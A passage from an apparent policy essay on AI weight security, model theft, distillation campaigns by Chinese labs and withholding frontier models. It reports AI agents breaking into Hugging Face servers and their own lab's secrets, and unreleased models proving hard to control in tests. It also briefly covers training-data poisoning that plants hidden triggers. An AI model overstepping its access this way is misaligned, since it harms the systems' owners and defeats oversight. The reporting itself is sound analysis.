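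*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter essay, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. That would fit modest progress in the year since Thiergart's estimate. RAND's 2026 study of insights says only that most frontier developers might already be taking the measures at the lower levels.

The security goals in AI companies' own policies show what the companies consider adequate, but they are poor evidence of how well the defenses work. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, compares policies from 12 companies and lists protecting weights as a common element. Google DeepMind's policy recommends security from about SL2 to SL4, with the highest level for models that can do AI research almost without people. Anthropic's 2025 policy aimed to stop most attackers but not the most capable states.

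Two incidents in 2026 suggest that the defenses have gaps. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on its launch day. Using a model this way is much less serious than copying its weights, because the owner can cut off access. But Anthropic was withholding this model from the public.

International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that in the other incident, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into 41 servers at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, then got into OpenAI's systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets. "Secrets" usually means passwords and access keys, which can help an intruder reach the weights but are not the weights themselves. An agent running inside a company resembles an insider, and SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so a lab could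 meet SL3 in most respects and still not be protected against its own agents.

### What the highest level would take

In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the requirements that take years to prepare. Its goal is that by 2028 or 2029 labs will be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to it.

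Under the draft, a lab would develop its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves" inside that network. Each enclave would be within a single building and run only approved code. Hardware at its edge would limit how much data could leave, even if every other defense failed. Larger transfers would require encrypted drives.

The buildings would follow American government rules for rooms that hold top-secret intelligence, including shielding against stray radio signals. Visitors without the highest clearance would need an escort in the sensitive areas, and no one could work there alone. The AI chips would decrypt the weights only inside themselves, so that an attacker who controlled the rest of the server would see nothing useful. Current chips fall short of this. Some of the protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a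 separate processor, and commercial products generally don't promise to resist physical attack.

SL5 could restrict how a lab trains, because a run spread over several campuses might be impossible if large transfers had to go by courier. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question. If nobody finds a solution, a lab will have to fit its largest training runs onto one site or accept weaker security.

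SL5 could also cut the model off from customers. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody could extract its weights. Cryptographers have had decades to learn how to use a secret key millions of times without exposing it, but AI developers have no comparable experience. SL5 is therefore most practical for a model that a lab uses mainly for its own research. Thiergart and colleagues have this use in mind because they expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from automated research inside the lab.

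Vetting staff may be just as difficult. By some measures nearly half of top AI researchers come from China, and AI Frontiers warns that government background checks might be impossible to complete for many of the people a lab would want to hire. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. But Nevo stressed that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups, because most researchers don't need to read the weights directly.

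### Known leaks and a delivery by briefcase

RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be taken back. The certain case was Meta's LLaMA, whose weights someone posted publicly online about a week after Meta offered them to approved researchers in February 2023. The second came in January 2024, when the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a compressed copy of an older model.

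In both cases the weights leaked after the developer had given them to other people, so neither is much evidence of how well a lab can guard weights it hasn't shared. They do show that a leak can't be undone, since Meta could ask websites to remove LLaMA but couldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded.

OpenAI took much more care when it gave weights to the American government. It announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then one of the company's best models.

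Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August that Venado was running o3 on a classified network. The detail about the briefcases comes from Vox's reporting, not from the laboratory's statement about the installation. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet, so OpenAI could supply the model without sending the weights over a public network or leaving them on an internet-connected machine.

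This method works well for an occasional delivery to a closed site, but it would be much less practical for a product that runs in dozens of data centers and gets a new version every few weeks. It also makes the owner depend on the host's security. The nuclear weapons laboratory is probably better guarded than OpenAI's offices, but a rented data center abroad might not be, especially if the local intelligence service could order the data center's staff to cooperate.

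### Whether the labs are already penetrated

There is no publicly documented case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. Lohn's (2026) testimony to a congressional commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, describes Chinese efforts to obtain AI researchers, smuggled chips and American models' outputs, but cites no case of stolen weights.

A stronger claim, that foreign intelligence services are already inside the leading labs' networks, rests on indirect evidence. RAND points out that intruders have got into American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, and Andrew Lohn notes that many AI companies are young and have little experience of sophisticated espionage. If the labs are at about SL3, their defenses are below the level RAND thinks necessary to stop even routine operations by a leading state.

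In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained details of how its AI systems were designed, according to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*. OpenAI reportedly believed the hacker was a private individual. A state could presumably have done the same, though messages are much easier to reach than weights.

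The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. Laws in California and New York have only generic requirements for reporting incidents, according to Lohn, so a lab that discovered a theft might be able to keep it secret.

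Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a state has stolen a frontier model, and a 20 percent chance that the public would have heard by now if it had. Hearing nothing should lower the estimated chance of theft only to about 44 percent (0.4 ÷ 0.9). These numbers are invented, but the adjustment stays small as long as most thefts remain secret.

The performance of Chinese models is more informative about theft for commercial use. If a Chinese company had stolen the best American weights and released a product based on them, its model should have caught up suddenly. Chinese models have improved quickly but remained months behind on most measures. Their performance wouldn't reveal theft by an intelligence service that used the stolen model only for its own work.

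Labs can hide an identifying mark in a model's weights. Brown and colleagues found that such marks are cheap to add and fairly hard to remove. A mark would help prove theft if the owner could examine the suspect file, but a spy agency is unlikely to allow that.

At least one state has probably had some access to a leading lab's internal systems, given the number of labs, the motive and the quality of the labs' defenses. It is much less certain that any state has copied the weights of a frontier model. The Cipher Brief warns that secrecy could leave Chinese hackers knowing more about unreleased American models than American officials do.

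### What a thief gains

A thief needs few chips to run a stolen model. A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1,000 GB of memory, and an H100 has 80 GB, so the weights fit on 13 chips. A thief would probably use two servers with eight chips each, which leaves some memory for users' conversations. A single smuggled lot of 200 to 300 chips could run a dozen or more copies, each handling many requests at once.

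This is enough for an intelligence service to look for software flaws, but far too little for a company to serve a hundred million customers. A shortage of chips therefore limits the commercial use of stolen weights much more than their military use. The thief also has to write software to run the model, which may take longer if the owner designed the model for unusual chips.

The weights reveal some of the methods behind the model. A thief can see the layout of the network and study how the model responds to changes. But the weights don't contain the training data, the graders or a record of what the lab tried and rejected. A developer that wanted to train the next model would still have to work out most of that.

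Stolen weights have other uses. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip out the model's safeguards and redistribute it. The Cipher Brief describes a "take and transfer" approach, in which Chinese developers would use a stolen model to train smaller, cheaper ones. They could then spread many of its abilities widely even if they lacked the chips to run the original at scale.

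Lohn thinks that China had limited reasons to steal models until recently, but that those reasons are growing. The strongest models now give an advantage in cyberattacks, and some are not available to the public. Lohn told the commission that if China wanted to know what Mythos could do, "they have to steal it." American labs also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws that their models have found, which makes the labs even more attractive targets.

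But Lohn points out that China blocks American AI services and worries about depending on foreign technology. Researchers have shown that as few as 250 documents in the training data can plant a hidden trigger in a model. A Chinese agency might therefore hesitate to use stolen weights for sensitive work, since it couldn't be sure they had no hidden trigger.

### Whether theft ends a lead or buys months

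*AI Security Priorities* says that stolen weights could erase "potentially years" of technological advantage. That estimate is probably too high for a single theft today, because the American lead seems to be less than a year. A thief can't gain more than that lead unless it uses the stolen model to pull ahead.

The gain is also shorter than the full lead, because a stolen model is already some months old and the thief needs time to get it running:

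Months gained = lead − age of the model when stolen − time to set it up

Suppose a rival is nine months behind and steals a model that the leader finished two months ago. The rival's own program would have matched that model in seven months. If setup takes a month, the theft gives the rival six months with a better model than it could have built itself. If the stolen model is six months old, the gain is only two months.

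With a lead of 18 months, the first theft would advance the thief by 15 months instead of six. Chip controls that lengthen the lead therefore make the weights more valuable to steal. A government that tightens the controls but leaves the labs' security unchanged could lose much of the benefit.

A lead of even a few months can matter a lot in cybersecurity. A state with a model like Mythos could search for flaws in its rivals' systems before the rivals fixed them, and could use what it found long after the model was out of date. For ordinary commercial uses, a six-month-old model is usually just a somewhat worse product.

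The view that theft ends a lead is most plausible when the stolen model can do AI research on its own. A rival could use such a model to improve its next one, so the gain would last after the stolen weights became obsolete. Thiergart and colleagues cite the case of a lab close to fully automated research as a main reason to build SL5.

After a theft, the leader would still have the same model and more chips to run it on. If the AI Futures Project's estimate for a tenfold cut in research compute also held for smaller cuts, a rival with the same model but a seventh of the leader's compute would take about four and a half times as long to get through a period of very rapid progress. The theft would then remove the leader's head start but not its greater speed. This would change if the rival had nearly as many chips, or if it used the stolen model to find methods that needed far fewer of them.

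Repeated theft is more dangerous than a single theft. In the example above, a rival that could copy every new model two months after the leader finished it would stay about three months behind instead of nine, for as long as it had access. Detecting intruders quickly may therefore protect more of the lead than building stronger outer defenses that still let in an occasional attacker.

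## What using or releasing a model gives away

A rival can learn from a model's outputs without stealing its weights. Anyone who can send the model questions can find out what it does well, and a developer that collects enough answers can train its own model on them. A lab can avoid this by not releasing the model, but then it gives up sales, and other signs may still reveal that the model exists.

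### Learning from a rival's answers

To distill a rival's stronger model, a developer picks a skill such as coding and prepares a large set of tasks. It sends them to the rival's model, saves the answers and discards the bad ones. It then trains its own model to predict the good answers token by token, much as in pre-training.

This saves compute because a model learning by trial and error may fail many times before it finds a correct solution, and every attempt uses chips. The stronger model supplies the solution at once. Its most valuable outputs are reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before its final answer, because they show how to reach a solution. The stronger model can also write practice tasks and grade the weaker model's attempts, so distillation can replace some of the expensive curated data labs buy.

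Epoch AI bases its guess of a several-fold saving in compute, but probably not a tenfold one, on evidence that it calls patchy:

- Qwen2.5. Training these Alibaba models on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 raised their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, as much as several times more pre-training compute would have. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the saving was at least a hundredfold.
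- Olmo 3. This open model beat the best open models of its size on several tests, with a sixth of the training tokens. Its makers used distillation along with other improvements, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.
- OpenAI's "mini" models. OpenAI distills these from larger models, and they plausibly have several times fewer weights. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, though the mini models do worse on some tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

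Distillation can't transfer all of a model's ability to a much smaller one. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a mathematics exam, while a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Distilled models may also do well on the skills their makers targeted but worse on others. A model that has to reason in many different settings usually still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning, which takes chips.

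A threefold saving would be worth five to eight months, so distillation alone could explain the extra factor of about two by which Chinese labs seem to have caught up.

### The accusations against Chinese labs

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of secretly training on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly bought access from resellers that ran large networks of these accounts.

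Anthropic based its attributions mainly on technical records of the requests. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, so the release gave Anthropic almost no head start.

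Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes later and much larger campaigns.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |
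| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

Better detection may explain part of the increase. The totals also combine different uses of Claude. Alibaba allegedly used it both to collect reasoning traces and to help with its own AI research. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved copies for training.

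Distilling a model takes surprisingly little data. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning can be distilled with about 4 billion tokens, according to Epoch AI, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion, or about 7,700 per exchange. At the same rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to just over 1 billion tokens, and DeepSeek used some of those exchanges to grade answers. The exchanges reported in February could therefore explain much of MiniMax's progress but little of DeepSeek's, unless DeepSeek also collected data that Anthropic missed or that came from other companies' models.

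The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint warning in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accuse six developers of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy, and they say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

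GPT-5 can't have contributed to the original R1, although the agencies list it among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3.

China's commerce ministry called the American accusations groundless on September 9. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson said distillation was a normal practice and that American companies had also used it on Chinese models. The spokesperson did not address the alleged fake accounts, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms.

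Anthropic calls distillation legitimate when labs use it on their own models, but objects to fraud and breaches of its terms. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation is not illegal. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' outputs. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the American labs' records. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute and uses the accusations to argue for chip controls.

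Distillation can also expose the follower's own secrets. According to Anthropic, the requests that Moonshot passed on included surveillance video from a user probably affiliated with the Chinese military, and DeepSeek's included the full specifications of a Chinese technology company's main AI program. If these accounts are accurate, Chinese labs exposed this material to an American company by sending it to Claude.

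### What the countermeasures have achieved

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same reduction. Claude now summarizes its reasoning instead of showing it in full, and Anthropic restricts how new accounts can edit earlier parts of a conversation.

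Even a 99 percent cut might not be enough. It would reduce a campaign like Alibaba's from 151 million exchanges to 1.5 million, which at 7,700 tokens each is still about 12 billion tokens, three times the amount needed to distill R1. A model learns less from summaries than from full reasoning, though, so the remaining data would probably be less useful.

Blocking accounts also doesn't stop the resale of saved conversations. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts from data vendors, and that MiniMax ran its own reselling service through a shell company. The American agencies advise labs to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. This could make stolen data less useful, but honest customers who were wrongly suspected would also get worse answers.

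The best outside evidence that the defenses work comes from Zhipu. It planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but delayed it, and an unnamed source cited by The Business Times blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. On November 23 Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights, about a quarter of the number planned for GLM-5.5. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match much larger models. If that is true, Zhipu found another way to make progress when distillation became harder.

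The American government has acted less directly. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, notes that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. That list restricts what American companies may sell to the firms on it. The executive branch also had no comprehensive policy on distillation. The November rule on overseas data centers isn't mainly about answers from American models, but it makes them harder to exploit because a follower still needs chips to train on them.

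### Holding a model back

Rivals can distill a model only if they can query it. By limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, Anthropic made the model much harder to copy this way. The partners, who joined a program called Project Glasswing, could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Eight months earlier, AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) had suggested a similar approach, an "adaptation buffer" in which defenders use a new ability before attackers can.

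The limited release did little to hide what the model could do. Anthropic publicized the jump in Firefox's bug fixes and quoted a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared China to someone sharpening swords while the other side mounts a Gatling gun. China therefore knew the model existed and roughly how strong it was, but its labs couldn't buy access.

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, November 24), attributes this to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who also said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only,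 while others wanted to stop training new ones.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company's new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even when this is costly. In the replies Axios reported, neither spokesperson denied that stronger models exist. The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" could mean a few months of progress or much more.

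### How long models stay unreleased

AI Frontiers states that every model behind the major AI products spends months inside its company before release. The cases with known dates support this, but there are few of them.

| Model | First known inside the company | First available outside | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, when OpenAI finished training it | March 2023 | 7 months |
| OpenAI's o1 | November 2023, if the secret project Q* led to it | September 2024 | At least 10 months |
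| OpenAI's mathematics olympiad model | Summer 2025 | Still unreleased in late August 2025, with release months away | At least several months |
| Mythos Preview | February 2026 | April 2026, to partners only | 2 months |

The GPT-4 dates come from OpenAI's safety document for the model. The o1 figure measures the age of the idea, so OpenAI probably had the finished model for less time before releasing it. Mythos Preview had the shortest delay, but it went only to partners, and the public had to wait longer for a comparable model.

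A frontier model spends an estimated three to seven months inside its company before the public can use it. This estimate is probably too low for the strongest models of late 2026, because the average excludes models that are never released. If companies adopt the internal-only policy that some employees want, past delays will be a poor guide to future ones.

These delays affect how a rival should measure the lead. If both sides progress at the same speed:

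Full lead = gap between released models + leader's delay − rival's delay

Suppose Chinese models are five months behind on public tests, American labs hold their models back for five months, and Chinese labs hold theirs back for one. The full lead is then nine months, but an analyst who looked only at public models would conclude that it was five. A Chinese analyst could ask Chinese labs about their delay, but would have to guess the American one.

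Public rankings would become a less accurate measure of the gap if American labs stopped releasing frontier models. Chinese models would catch up with the last public American ones within about five months, and the rankings would then show a tie or a Chinese lead. The real gap might not have changed, or it might have grown because Chinese labs would have no new American models to distill.

Chinese labs may also hold back more in the future. Anthropic observes that they seem to be moving away from openly releasing their best models. Outsiders can still test a model if a lab sells access to it without publishing the weights. But if a Chinese lab kept a model entirely internal, American analysts would make the same mistake in reverse.

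### What gives a held-back model away

A company that holds a model back usually still wants to use it, and the results can be hard to explain without mentioning the model. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Then, in six papers dated December 4, 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, GeekRadar reported. It did so by constructing "exotic" spheres, which can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. OpenAI's main result comes with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

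A rival can therefore confirm the result without trusting OpenAI or having access to its model. It learns that the model exists and is at least good enough at mathematics to produce this proof. The proof doesn't show how many attempts the model made, how much compute they took, how it was trained, or how good it is at writing software or planning a cyberattack. The publication date shows only the latest the company could have gained the ability, which it may already have had for months.

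Other signs come from the people and organizations around the model:

- Safety reports and incidents. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety events, including the Hugging Face break-in. An explanation of such an event tells a rival something about what the models can do. A change in security can do so too, since some companies' policies tie stricter protection to stronger abilities.
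- Partners. Each partner adds people who know how the model performs. Software fixes also have to reach users, so a rival can see when a company suddenly starts fixing many more bugs.
- Staff. If more than two dozen people will describe internal debates to a journalist, an intelligence service can probably find someone to describe them as well. Employees also drop hints in public. Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.
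- Unexplained effects. A lab might start releasing better products with no more staff, or a state might suddenly break into systems that had resisted it for years. Each has other possible explanations, but several at once would be suspicious.
- Compute. If an analyst sees a lab's compute grow quickly while its public models barely improve, the lab may have a better one in reserve. It may also be serving more customers or running failed experiments.

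A state can hide the effects of using a secret model if it accepts some inconvenience. In the Second World War, British codebreakers read messages that gave the routes of Axis supply ships in the Mediterranean. Before attacking, the British often sent a reconnaissance plane for the ships' crews to see, so that the enemy would blame the plane. A state with a secret model that finds software flaws would have to take similar care, and sometimes leave a flaw unused because it could not plausibly have found the flaw without the model.

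Labs choose to publish mathematical proofs because they want the credit. If they had kept the Riemann and Poincaré results secret, outsiders would have known less about their models. A rival that relies on published results therefore sees mainly the abilities that a lab wants to show.

### A known finding with secret content

In late 2026 the labs also had results they chose not to publish. According to Digg's summary of a New York Times report from early December, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The labs had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on December 5, they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models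 from helping to develop new attacks.

A foreign government can therefore learn from the public statement that two American labs found weaknesses that worried the NSA, but not how to exploit them. It also has only a vague idea of how serious they are, because "no immediate threat" could describe a minor flaw or a major one that would take years to turn into an attack.

As with earlier breakthroughs, the news alone gives rivals a reason to search, and a state with capable models can put more of them to work on cryptography. In a December essay, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser similarly argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. For that reason she opposed slowing the research, though she supported careful disclosure.

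Fixing the weaknesses could also reveal them. If a government told banks and software companies to stop using a certain method, experts everywhere would know to look for a weakness in it. Restricting the findings may give defenders time to prepare a replacement, but the secret becomes harder to keep once they start installing the replacement.

### Whether a state should want its models released

Releasing a model lets its developer sell access to it, which helps pay for the next generation of chips. That revenue matters a great deal if the lead rests mainly on compute. Anthropic counts revenue and financing among America's main advantages over China.

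Releasing a model also brings influence. Anthropic treats global distribution as one of four fronts in the competition. If American labs withheld their best models, some foreign customers would buy Chinese ones instead. Many of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to models from different companies, are already Chinese. But Epoch AI cautions that OpenRouter usage is a misleading measure of popularity, because most Claude users probably don't go through it.

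One argument for withholding a model is that rivals who can't query it can't train their own models on its outputs. They also have more trouble finding its strengths and weaknesses. The state gets exclusive use of the model's most sensitive abilities, such as finding flaws in software. A lab can also use the model to speed up its own research, and AI Frontiers questions why the lab would sell competitors a tool that could help them catch up.

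The formula for converting compute into months gives a rough comparison. Suppose withholding a model denies a rival a threefold compute saving through distillation, which is worth about five months at the fastest growth rate. Suppose it also costs the leader enough revenue that its compute, relative to its original plan, falls by a fifth every year. That loses about one month of lead per year, so withholding would leave the leader better off for around five years. If compute relative to the plan fell by half every year, the benefit would last less than two years.

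These figures are invented, and they probably overstate the benefit of withholding. A rival could still distill the older models that remain on sale, so it would keep part of its saving. On the other hand, a lab with fewer customers can use more of its chips for research, at least until it has to pay for new ones. The calculation also leaves out influence abroad and public safety.

Labs can also offer limited access to a model. They can sell its answers but hide its reasoning, give the strongest model only to partners, or release a version with weaker abilities in sensitive fields. Mills describes another proposal, in which companies keep frontier models internal and outsiders benefit from them through products for business, science and mathematics. Rivals would still see some of the models' outputs, but they would learn less from a finished drug design or report than from asking the model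 unlimited questions.

When and how widely to release a model depends on what it can do. Early release makes sense for a model that does ordinary office work, because rivals will soon have something similar and the leader can earn money in the meantime. If a model finds serious flaws in widely used software, restricting access for even a few months can give defenders time to fix them. The case for withholding is strongest for a model that greatly speeds up AI research, since its owner can use it to extend the lead. Rivals would also most want to steal such a model.

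In the United States, companies mostly make this choice themselves, and the government may not know what systems they have. AI Frontiers proposes requiring companies to tell the government about their most capable internal systems, including how they use and protect them. It also proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests some models before release, start testing them earlier in development.
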